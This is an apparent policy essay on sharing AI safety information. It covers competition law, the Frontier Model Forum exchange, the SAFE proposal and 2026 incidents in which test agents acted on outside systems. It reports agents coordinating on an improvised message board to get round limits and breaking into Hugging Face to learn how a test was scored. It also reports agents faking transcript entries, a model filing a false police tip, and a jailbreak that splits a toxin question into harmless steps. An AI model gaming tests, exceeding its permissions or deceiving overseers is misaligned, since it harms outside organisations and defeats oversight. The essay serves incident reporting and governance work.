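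The two sides differ most over an agreement to pause development. Under such an agreement, if one model failed a safety test, several developers would all stop training similar models until they found a remedy. Felstead thinks this may be the most useful measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition. Developers that defended a joint pause on safety grounds would face the same difficulty, and guidance from two agencies might not protect them.

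### Three pieces of AI information

The answer therefore depends on what a developer wants to tell its rivals.

| Information | Does the 2015 Act cover it? | Competition-law risk of telling rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Yes if it threatens a computer system or its data, otherwise doubtful | Low |
| A dangerous-capability result for an unreleased model | Mostly not | Moderate, depending on the details |
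| A training schedule | No | High |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. One that makes an AI assistant send its user's private files to a stranger fits the Act's definition of a threat indicator, because it defeats a control that protects information on a computer system. The definition fits poorly when a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. Under the Act, a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, whereas the chatbot's refusal protects people outside the system. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use. A lawyer could argue that any jailbreak attacks the integrity of the model, but companies would be reluctant to be the first to test this in court.

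Developers do not need the antitrust exemption to share either jailbreak lawfully. Sharing them reveals nothing to a rival about prices or plans, and both companies' customers benefit from the fix. Guidance from the agencies would probably be enough to reassure developers about competition law. The Act's other protections, against lawsuits and public-records requests, would still not cover the nerve-agent case.

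Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The Act covers any flaws the model found in other companies' software, because those are security vulnerabilities. The finding about the model itself is less clearly covered, because it describes a capability that nobody has yet used in an attack. If the dangerous capability were in biology, the Act would not apply.

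Rivals have good reason to want this result, since their own models may soon have the same skill. But they would also learn from it how capable the developer's next product is, and perhaps that it is nearly ready. The developer could reduce the competition risk by describing the skill and the test while leaving out other scores, the training method and the release date. It could also send the result to a neutral custodian or a government body, which could advise every developer to run the same test. Clearer law would help most here, because the information is valuable for safety but a cautious lawyer has good reason to object to sharing it.

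A training schedule shows when a developer will start its next large model, how much computing power it will use and when it expects to finish. The 2015 Act expressly excludes this kind of future competitive planning from its competition-law exemption. Rivals could use the schedule to time their own releases or to slow down together. The schedule may still matter for safety, since a regulator that knows a much larger model is coming can prepare to test it. Kolt and colleagues would send such details only to governments, which a developer could do without an exemption.

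### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical industries. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible security improvements. Building trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons among AI developers, industry and government came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors have a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services. Those companies would benefit less directly from a sharing centre than from some of the paper's other recommendations, such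 as security audits.

A centre limited to the largest developers could not offer its members much anonymity. If hospitals, banks and software firms that use AI models also joined, a report that an AI assistant had leaked files could have come from any of hundreds of organisations. These members would also see failures that the developers miss. But developers would probably hesitate to tell hundreds of customers about an unrepaired weakness, so the centre would need a smaller group for such reports, with a label like Red or Amber to restrict further sharing.

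Legal protection would depend on how Congress renews the 2015 Act. Daniel thinks its current definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. The House defence bill would add a definition of AI and deal with AI used for cybersecurity. It would help a centre concerned with hacking and stolen models, but the Act would probably still not cover a developer that wanted to warn others about a chatbot's advice on nerve agents.

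## The Frontier Model Forum and SAFE: exchanges among AI companies

AI companies have begun to build their own exchanges without waiting for Congress. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share safety information only with one another. In August 2026, a much larger group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an open exchange that would collect reports of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Forum's exchange is running, but the Forum publishes very little about it. SAFE has detailed draft rules but does not seem to have started work.

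### What the Forum's members agreed

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. From its launch in July 2023, the Forum's mandate included setting up ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others with a stake in AI.

The agreement came 20 months later. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent the preceding year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. They also held trial briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI several reports on threats, and the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them.

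Members may share three kinds of information:

- flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, and details of who is behind them; and
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking, at helping to make chemical or biological weapons, or at acting without human control.

All three are early-warning data. Incidents are not on the list, although an incident may reveal a flaw or a dangerous capability that is.

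Suppose company A's model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, but a tester gets the answer by splitting the question into eight harmless-looking steps. Company A shares the steps through the Forum. The other five companies try them on their own models and, where the steps work, retrain the model or add a filter.

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use what they receive for nine purposes: detecting threats, training safer models, preparing for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety rules, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in their own systems. They may not use A's eight steps to make a model better at chemistry or to persuade A's customers to leave.

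These rules work only if someone can detect a breach. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has not described any audit of how members use the information, or any penalty for misusing it. Some misuse would be very hard to spot. For instance, a member may turn a shared flaw into training examples that close a safety gap, and outsiders can't tell whether those examples also made the model more capable.

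A member that learns of a rival's dangerous capability could weaken its own safeguards. Several developers judge a model's risk partly by comparing it with competitors' models. If a developer learns that two rivals' models can also help to design a toxin, it may decide that its own model adds little danger and release it with fewer restrictions. The agreement allows members to use shared information to write internal safety rules, so it is unclear whether it forbids them from using that information to justify looser restrictions.

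### What the first year produced

About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* briefly reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this helped them make their models safer. Its staff also used the material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a student or an attacker might ask.

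The update contains no counts, response times or outside evaluation, so readers can't tell whether a collection of jailbreaks holds 20 entries or 20,000. NASA publishes the number of reports it receives, and the European Medicines Agency publishes the share that arrive late, including those from its own member states. The Forum could release similar totals at little risk. If it announced that members had shared 300 flaws in a year, a member that had sent 50 would learn only that the other five had sent 250. Publishing the typical time between finding a flaw and warning other members would be even more useful.

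An outside researcher could also test the exchange without the Forum's help. Suppose she has 50 fairly minor jailbreaks that work on all six companies' models. She reports 25 of them, chosen at random, to one company and keeps the rest private for a month. She then tests all 50 on the other five companies' models. If 20 of the reported jailbreaks have stopped working, but only five of the unreported ones have, the first company is probably passing on warnings. If there is no difference, she would learn less, because the first company may have thought the jailbreaks too minor to pass on.

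Until someone runs a test like this or the Forum opens its records, outsiders must rely on the members' word that they are keeping the agreement. The companies' own safety policies add little assurance, since most let the company decide whether to take major steps, such as pausing development.

Governments and civil society groups still do not take part in the exchange, although the Forum's mandate names governments and "relevant stakeholders". The Forum plans to bring in other leading AI developers first through a pilot, and to build channels to governments and others as needed. In May 2026 it was still exploring what it might share with governments. There is no public sign that a seventh company has joined since. Mistral, a French developer, is not a member of the Forum, so a warning about company A's eight steps might never reach it.

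### The SAFE proposal

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). A few days earlier, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, had disclosed a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

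The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the SAFE draft for public comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat had written the draft with others in the alliance, which had more than 120 members by then.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft's main terms. Members would have to report an incident in which an AI system does any of the following:

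- gets into someone else's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

Companies would also report certain near misses. The duty would apply whatever the cause, so a company would have to report even if its agent had treated a real network as a simulation. This rule is sensible because finding out why an agent did something can take weeks, and the company can report in the meantime.

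| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six AI developers | Developers, businesses that use AI, cloud providers, researchers and others |
| What they share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and some near misses involving AI agents |
| Deadlines | None published | From "as soon as possible" to 90 days |
| Role of governments | None yet | Observers without control |
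| Who gets the results | Members | Members, those affected and, in part, the public |

Reports of near misses may be the most useful. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, an AI security firm, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails. He adds that the usual channels for handling software flaws suit agents badly, because when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no flaw to catalogue and no patch to issue.

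### One near miss, five deadlines

Suppose SAFE is running and a software company is testing an agent that is supposed to fix errors in a copy of the company's billing program. The agent finds an old password for a supplier's payroll server in a forgotten file and tries to log in. The login fails because the supplier has changed the password. An engineer notices the attempt and stops the agent.

The draft covers only some near misses, but this one probably qualifies. For comparison, voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 defines a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If the supplier had not changed its password, the agent would have got into the payroll system. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary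 SI incident practices* says the agencies also want companies to tell the government about near misses, so the company could report this one there too.

The two schemes may differ if a hacker had planted a hidden instruction in the file telling the agent to use the password. In that case, the US guidance would not treat the attempt as the agent's own failure, but the terms Axios describes make no such exception.

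Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports a deadline for telling customers that Axios does not mention. If all the deadlines run from 4 March, the company's timetable looks like this:

| Deadline | Step in the draft | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations | Tells the supplier about the attempt |
| 72 hours (Sunday 7 March) | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | Nothing, because the login failed |
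| Four business days (Wednesday 10 March) | Send SAFE a first confidential report | Describes what the agent did |
| 30 days (Saturday 3 April) | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Publishes a report or decides against it |
| 90 days (Wednesday 2 June) | Give an update on remediation | Says what it has fixed |

The supplier needs to hear first because it can check its own logs. If it finds that the agent had logged in with a different password an hour earlier, the near miss becomes an incident, and the company may have to notify people whose payroll records the agent could have read.

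By Wednesday the company may still not know why the agent tried the password. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines are often set as if the investigation had already finished, which leads to rushed and unreliable reports. SAFE's timetable largely avoids this problem because the company can send the facts in the first week and explain them later.

SAFE's analysts would then compare the report with others. If five more companies had seen agents use passwords they found, the analysts could recommend removing passwords from test files or blocking every login that a person has not approved. The Linux Foundation also expects SAFE to publish tests that any company could run, such as leaving a fake password in a file to see whether an agent tries it.

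The 30-day report would be more open than aviation incident reports. NASA removes the airline's name before anyone else can read a pilot's report, whereas a company that published its own findings would be publicly admitting its failure. But the draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a cautious lawyer can nearly always find a legal reason not to publish. Companies will probably publish few near misses unless someone else reviews their reasons for withholding them.

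The company would also be under little pressure to meet the 90-day deadline. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement, so a company that had fixed nothing by June would probably face only embarrassment.

### Flight recorders and lawyers

Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including the instructions they gave the agent, a record of its steps, the tools it used, and the accounts, permissions and passwords it had. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that it is like an aircraft's flight recorder. In the payroll case, its log would show which file held the password and whether anything in the agent's instructions had encouraged it to log in, details that an engineer writing from memory might leave out.

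The supplier's lawyers could also use the same log. Axios reports that the draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose an incident. TinyFish's newsletter article *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that anyone who sued could ask for the preserved records.

After a serious breach this may change little, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep the evidence anyway. It matters more for near misses, since a company might otherwise delete those logs after a few weeks. The failed login gives the supplier little to sue over. But if the company does nothing, and in August another agent finds another password and copies the whole payroll, the supplier could point to a report from March as proof that the company knew about the danger.

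This gives a company that reports a near miss a strong reason to fix the problem, but it also gives a company that doubts it can fix the problem a reason not to report it. One compromise would be a safe harbour that covers the report for the 90 days the draft allows for repairs and then lapses. The company would be protected while it worked on the problem, but it could not rely on the report for protection if it ignored the danger. SAFE can't grant this protection, because only legislators can bind courts and regulators. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act might protect a report about the forgotten password, which is an ordinary security flaw, but it is less likely to cover one about the agent's behaviour.

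Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. He was promoting the scheme, and a company can support a draft without intending to report its worst failures.

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, argued the opposite in a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He said that pilots report to NASA partly because reporting gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies the same after the summer's incidents. He added that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports it, while SAFE would depend on what companies choose to report. The article's author replied that SAFE would at least give the industry a common record.

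SAFE could have a partial substitute for radar, because agents leave traces in other people's systems. If the supplier were also a member, it could report the failed login itself, and the software company's failure to report it would be noticeable. An open exchange has an advantage over a closed one here, because the more organisations join, the more likely it is that the other party to a near miss is a member. Wider membership does not help when a developer discovers a dangerous capability in its own laboratory, since nobody else has seen it.

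### Nvidia, Hugging Face and the missing developers

The Linux Foundation says that no single company or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. Nvidia's influence will test that principle. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the company wanted to "get in front of" the debate in Washington about regulating AI, including open models, which anyone can download and run.

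The Open Secure AI Alliance also has a position in that debate. *AI security has to be built in the open*, its paper, argues that open models are a foundation of security and that they spread competition from model developers to chips, applications and services. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies run their own models. A developer of closed models, such as OpenAI, may reasonably worry that the alliance would use its failures as an argument for open models. In response, the draft proposes that SAFE treat both kinds of model alike.

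In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Both are among the five companies named as drafters, and one was the victim of the attack that preceded the proposal. The purchase would not give Nvidia control of an alliance with more than 100 members, but it could matter a great deal on a small committee. If each of the five drafters had one vote, Nvidia would control two votes and need only one ally for a majority.

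A limit of one vote for each corporate group would deal with that. Conflicts of interest over individual reports are harder to remove. A report might concern a model on Hugging Face's website, a rival to Nvidia's own models, or one of the many AI companies that buy Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia recused itself from all of these, it would take part in very little. SAFE would do better to leave the analysis to full-time staff with no ties to any member, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

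Members may also benefit from SAFE's recommendations. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announces the draft and describes dozens of members' products, including Nvidia's OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do. If SAFE advised companies to block unapproved logins, the makers of tools that do this would gain users. Many of the products are free, but they can still draw customers to a company's paid ones. SAFE could reduce this conflict of interest by describing what a safeguard must achieve and leaving the choice of product to the reader.

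Some of the most important developers, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, were not members of the alliance, Tech.eu reported on 9 October 2026. Microsoft was a member, and Amazon had joined on the day the draft came out, so only two of the Forum's six members also belonged to the alliance. Asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say that OpenAI was among them. TechCrunch had earlier reported that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance.

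Businesses that use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could still report failures to SAFE. Their logs would record what an agent did, but the developer has the training records and internal tests that might explain why. With only the logs, SAFE's analysts could tell companies how to contain an agent that tries passwords it finds, but perhaps not how to train an agent not to try them.

The alliance's website still listed SAFE as an open request for comments in September 2026, and there is no sign that the alliance has adopted it since. When Tech.eu asked Weatherford in October whether the alliance was more than a symbolic gesture, he pointed to the number of companies taking part. That shows interest, but a company risks very little by putting its name on a website. The number of reports from companies that had something to lose would be better evidence, but there have been none so far.

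### Who decides what outsiders learn

The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for keeping its exchange small and narrow. The first is that companies will stop sharing if they fear that a report will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a lost advantage. The second is that limiting the exchange to a few serious risks brings together the engineers who can fix those risks, without sending them too many unrelated messages.

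The risk of leaks is another reason to keep the group small. Suppose that each company that hears about an unrepaired jailbreak has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. If the other five members of the Forum hear about it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent. If 119 other members of a larger group hear about it, the chance is about 70 per cent. This is a strong argument for restricting news of a jailbreak that still works, but a much weaker one once every company has repaired the flaw.

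The argument against the Forum is that a group of developers decides which dangers count and what everyone else learns about them. Its agreement concentrates on threats to national security and public safety, so a chatbot that encourages users to harm themselves probably falls outside it. The developers may not hear of such cases at all. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizens' reports to give a more accurate picture of how AI causes harm.

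The CircleID article makes a related criticism of SAFE. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, is a former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake as a pilot to NASA. He notes that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, and that the SAFE draft includes no such institution. He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons, with narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers but would not have the final say on publication.

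Accascina also wants bodies such as the OECD to help define incident categories before SAFE begins a pilot, though they would not see confidential reports. He cites the internet's address system as a warning. The US government began handing its management to a private body in 1998, and in his view that body lacked international legitimacy until 2016. Categories are especially hard to change later, because old reports then no longer match new ones.

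Publishing the lessons lets companies benefit without contributing, a drawback that Accascina does not discuss. SAFE could adapt the ASIAS rule that only contributors get results by sending new tests to contributors at once and to the public 90 days later. Urgent warnings would have to go to everyone immediately.

The Forum's members already publish some of their own failures. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models and a new framework for disclosing such cases, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. OpenAI said that decisions about AI should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", but it still chooses which cases to release. An analyst at the research firm Omdia called the framework a step in the right direction, but noted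 that it was internal and voluntary.

Forum members Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they are modelling it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that can overturn its decisions, and without similar oversight the AI developers would be judging one another.

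An independent auditor could check the Forum's exchange without making it larger. The auditor would sign the same confidentiality terms as the members and read the records. It would keep the jailbreaks themselves secret but publish how many warnings there were in each category, how quickly they went out, and whether any member had received information for a year without contributing.

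## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who detected, who was told, who investigated

Several times in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing went beyond their assigned tasks and acted on other organisations' systems without permission. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. No exchange for sharing information about such incidents was running at the time, so outsiders learned of them only if a victim, a developer or an evaluator chose to disclose them.

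### The Hugging Face breach

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity during a cybersecurity test; the test continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator access to an internal system, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
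| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

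Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. The agents broke in over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that Thursday. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

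OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data were safe. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

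Each company held part of the evidence. If they had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible seven days after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it publicly.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which the August report describes.

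### What OpenAI knew before the attack

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board shared by agents, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules. After the alert of 27 June, staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that it did not need to be stopped.

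The June decision is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out harmless. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal system. It had blocked the weaknesses it knew about but had not changed how the agents behaved, and they were back on the internet on 8 July.

On 6 July OpenAI promptly told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had exploited. Software companies have long had routines for receiving such warnings. The more important news, that agents were working together to get around their limits, did not reach the right people even inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. OpenAI could have warned other developers through the Frontier Model Forum's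 exchange, but only if someone at OpenAI had first recognised the need for a warning.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Other victims and the authorities

The agents had also used other people's accounts on four other online services during the breach, and a few more in other tests. By 28 July OpenAI was telling the owners of these services directly. Its August report still calls one only "Organization 1", which may protect that company but also keeps its customers from knowing to ask it questions.

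OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### The outside investigators

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. They agreed terms on 29 July, and two METR employees and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

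OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

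OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what happened, in what order;
- how the agents reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated; and
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked to add.

METR found that the agents had set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July. Agents with impossible tasks were usually the first to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets may be impossible to break into as instructed. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this joint work on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release,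 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. On 21 July the company had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Another developer that believed the first explanation might have secured its test answers better, which would not have stopped these agents.

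### What the investigators could not answer

Some of the questions that matter most to other companies were outside the agreement:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances; and
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were good enough.

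The dates also excluded the events of May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but none of the seven questions covered how staff had handled them. After the collision near Washington National, by contrast, the NTSB examined the FAA's decisions as well as the aircraft's movements.

METR had to work with imperfect records, even within its remit. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no sign of more ambitious tampering but could not rule it out. They also could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

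To test whether OpenAI had given them enough records, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their files had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Outsiders can do this kind of check only if the company gives them two overlapping sets of records.

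The transcripts were so long that the investigators needed AI agents to read most of them, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, including a summary that failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. The NTSB took almost a year to determine the cause of the Washington collision.

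### Three dates for each incident

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between when an incident happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. Comparing these dates shows how long detection and notification took. For the Hugging Face incident, the table counts from the end of the attack and treats OpenAI's discovery of its own role as detection.

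| Incident | Happened | Company detected it | Affected party told | Days to detect | Days from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7 | 0 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44–74 | 10–40 |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | No date found | Up to 120 | Unknown |
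| A fourth organisation, Anthropic's tests | January | August | No date found | 182–242 | Unknown |

The starting date for the three organisations comes from the Anadolu news agency. A Google case that became public in September is missing from the table for lack of dates.

In the Philadelphia case, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, and for 72 of them Anthropic did not know what its model had done. The Medicare case took 84 days, and even if the company found the problem on August 1, detection took more than half of that time.

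Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, as the EU's 15-day deadline for drug makers does. If a rule had required Anthropic to tell the police within three days of detection, the total delay would have fallen only from 81 days to 75. Such a rule could even discourage companies from searching their logs, since finding an incident would start the deadline. To shorten the longest delays, a rule would also have to require regular searches.

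### How the incidents came to light

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The police could not have recognized the tip as false, because it appeared to come from a member of the public. Their system marked it as spam, so it never reached detectives, who might otherwise have spent weeks on a false lead.

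The US State Department was in a similar position in May and August, when a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the department's live website, Hoefer writes. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Hugging Face's security team recognised the signs of a break-in, but a false form looks like any other form, so the developer's logs may be the only place where anyone can discover it.

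The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found another case. It reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Government evaluators can report promptly because they run the tests themselves, but they cannot see what happens in a developer's own tests.

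Journalists played a smaller part in these cases, mostly reporting what the companies or victims had announced and sometimes pointing out what was missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

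### One disclosure leads to another

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed the breaches of three organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it found them in a review of its test transcripts. It also refers to OpenAI's disclosure and encourages other laboratories to do similar reviews. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also say that developers quickly found similar cases at other firms after the OpenAI breach. Anthropic's reference to OpenAI makes it likely that OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's, though the order of events does not prove this.

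SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. Preparing material for METR, which was investigating the first three cases, helped the company find that batch in August. It contained the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

A search also tends to find the kind of incident that prompted it. Anthropic's scan covered cybersecurity tests in which the models seemed to have had internet access. The Philadelphia tip came from a different activity, in which a model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic already had the tip in its records when it published its findings on 30 July, but nobody found it for another two months.

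Other developers can also recognise a pattern once several organisations have published accounts of incidents. METR notes that improvised message boards like the one OpenAI's agents used have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. A developer that knows this can check its own logs for such message boards, even if it has never had a breach.

### The companies' reasons and the victims' complaints

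The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, and said that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic replied in its public report that this and the other incidents it had found "had minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic is probably right that this tip had little effect, but that was because of a police spam filter, which Anthropic could not have counted on. The company had told its model never to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not told it to avoid forms. After finding the mistake, Anthropic stopped the automated test and added another check.

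Developers have a better excuse for being slow to detect incidents than for being slow to notify those affected. Incidents are hard to find among enormous numbers of transcripts, and an agent that submits a web form may be doing exactly what someone asked. Once a company has identified an incident, most of that difficulty is over. It may need a day or two to confirm the details, but the police needed to know that the tip they received at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July was false, not why the model had sent it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, while it was still working out what had happened.

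Fear of lawsuits, which Hoefer also raises, is a more serious reason for delay. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, The Pulse of NH reports. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

This fear justifies care in explaining an incident, but much less care in giving the first warning. A company can tell a victim what happened to the victim's systems or website without saying whose decision led to it. SAFE's draft rules separate the first warning from the explanation, though some companies will hesitate to give even the warning unless a law protects them.

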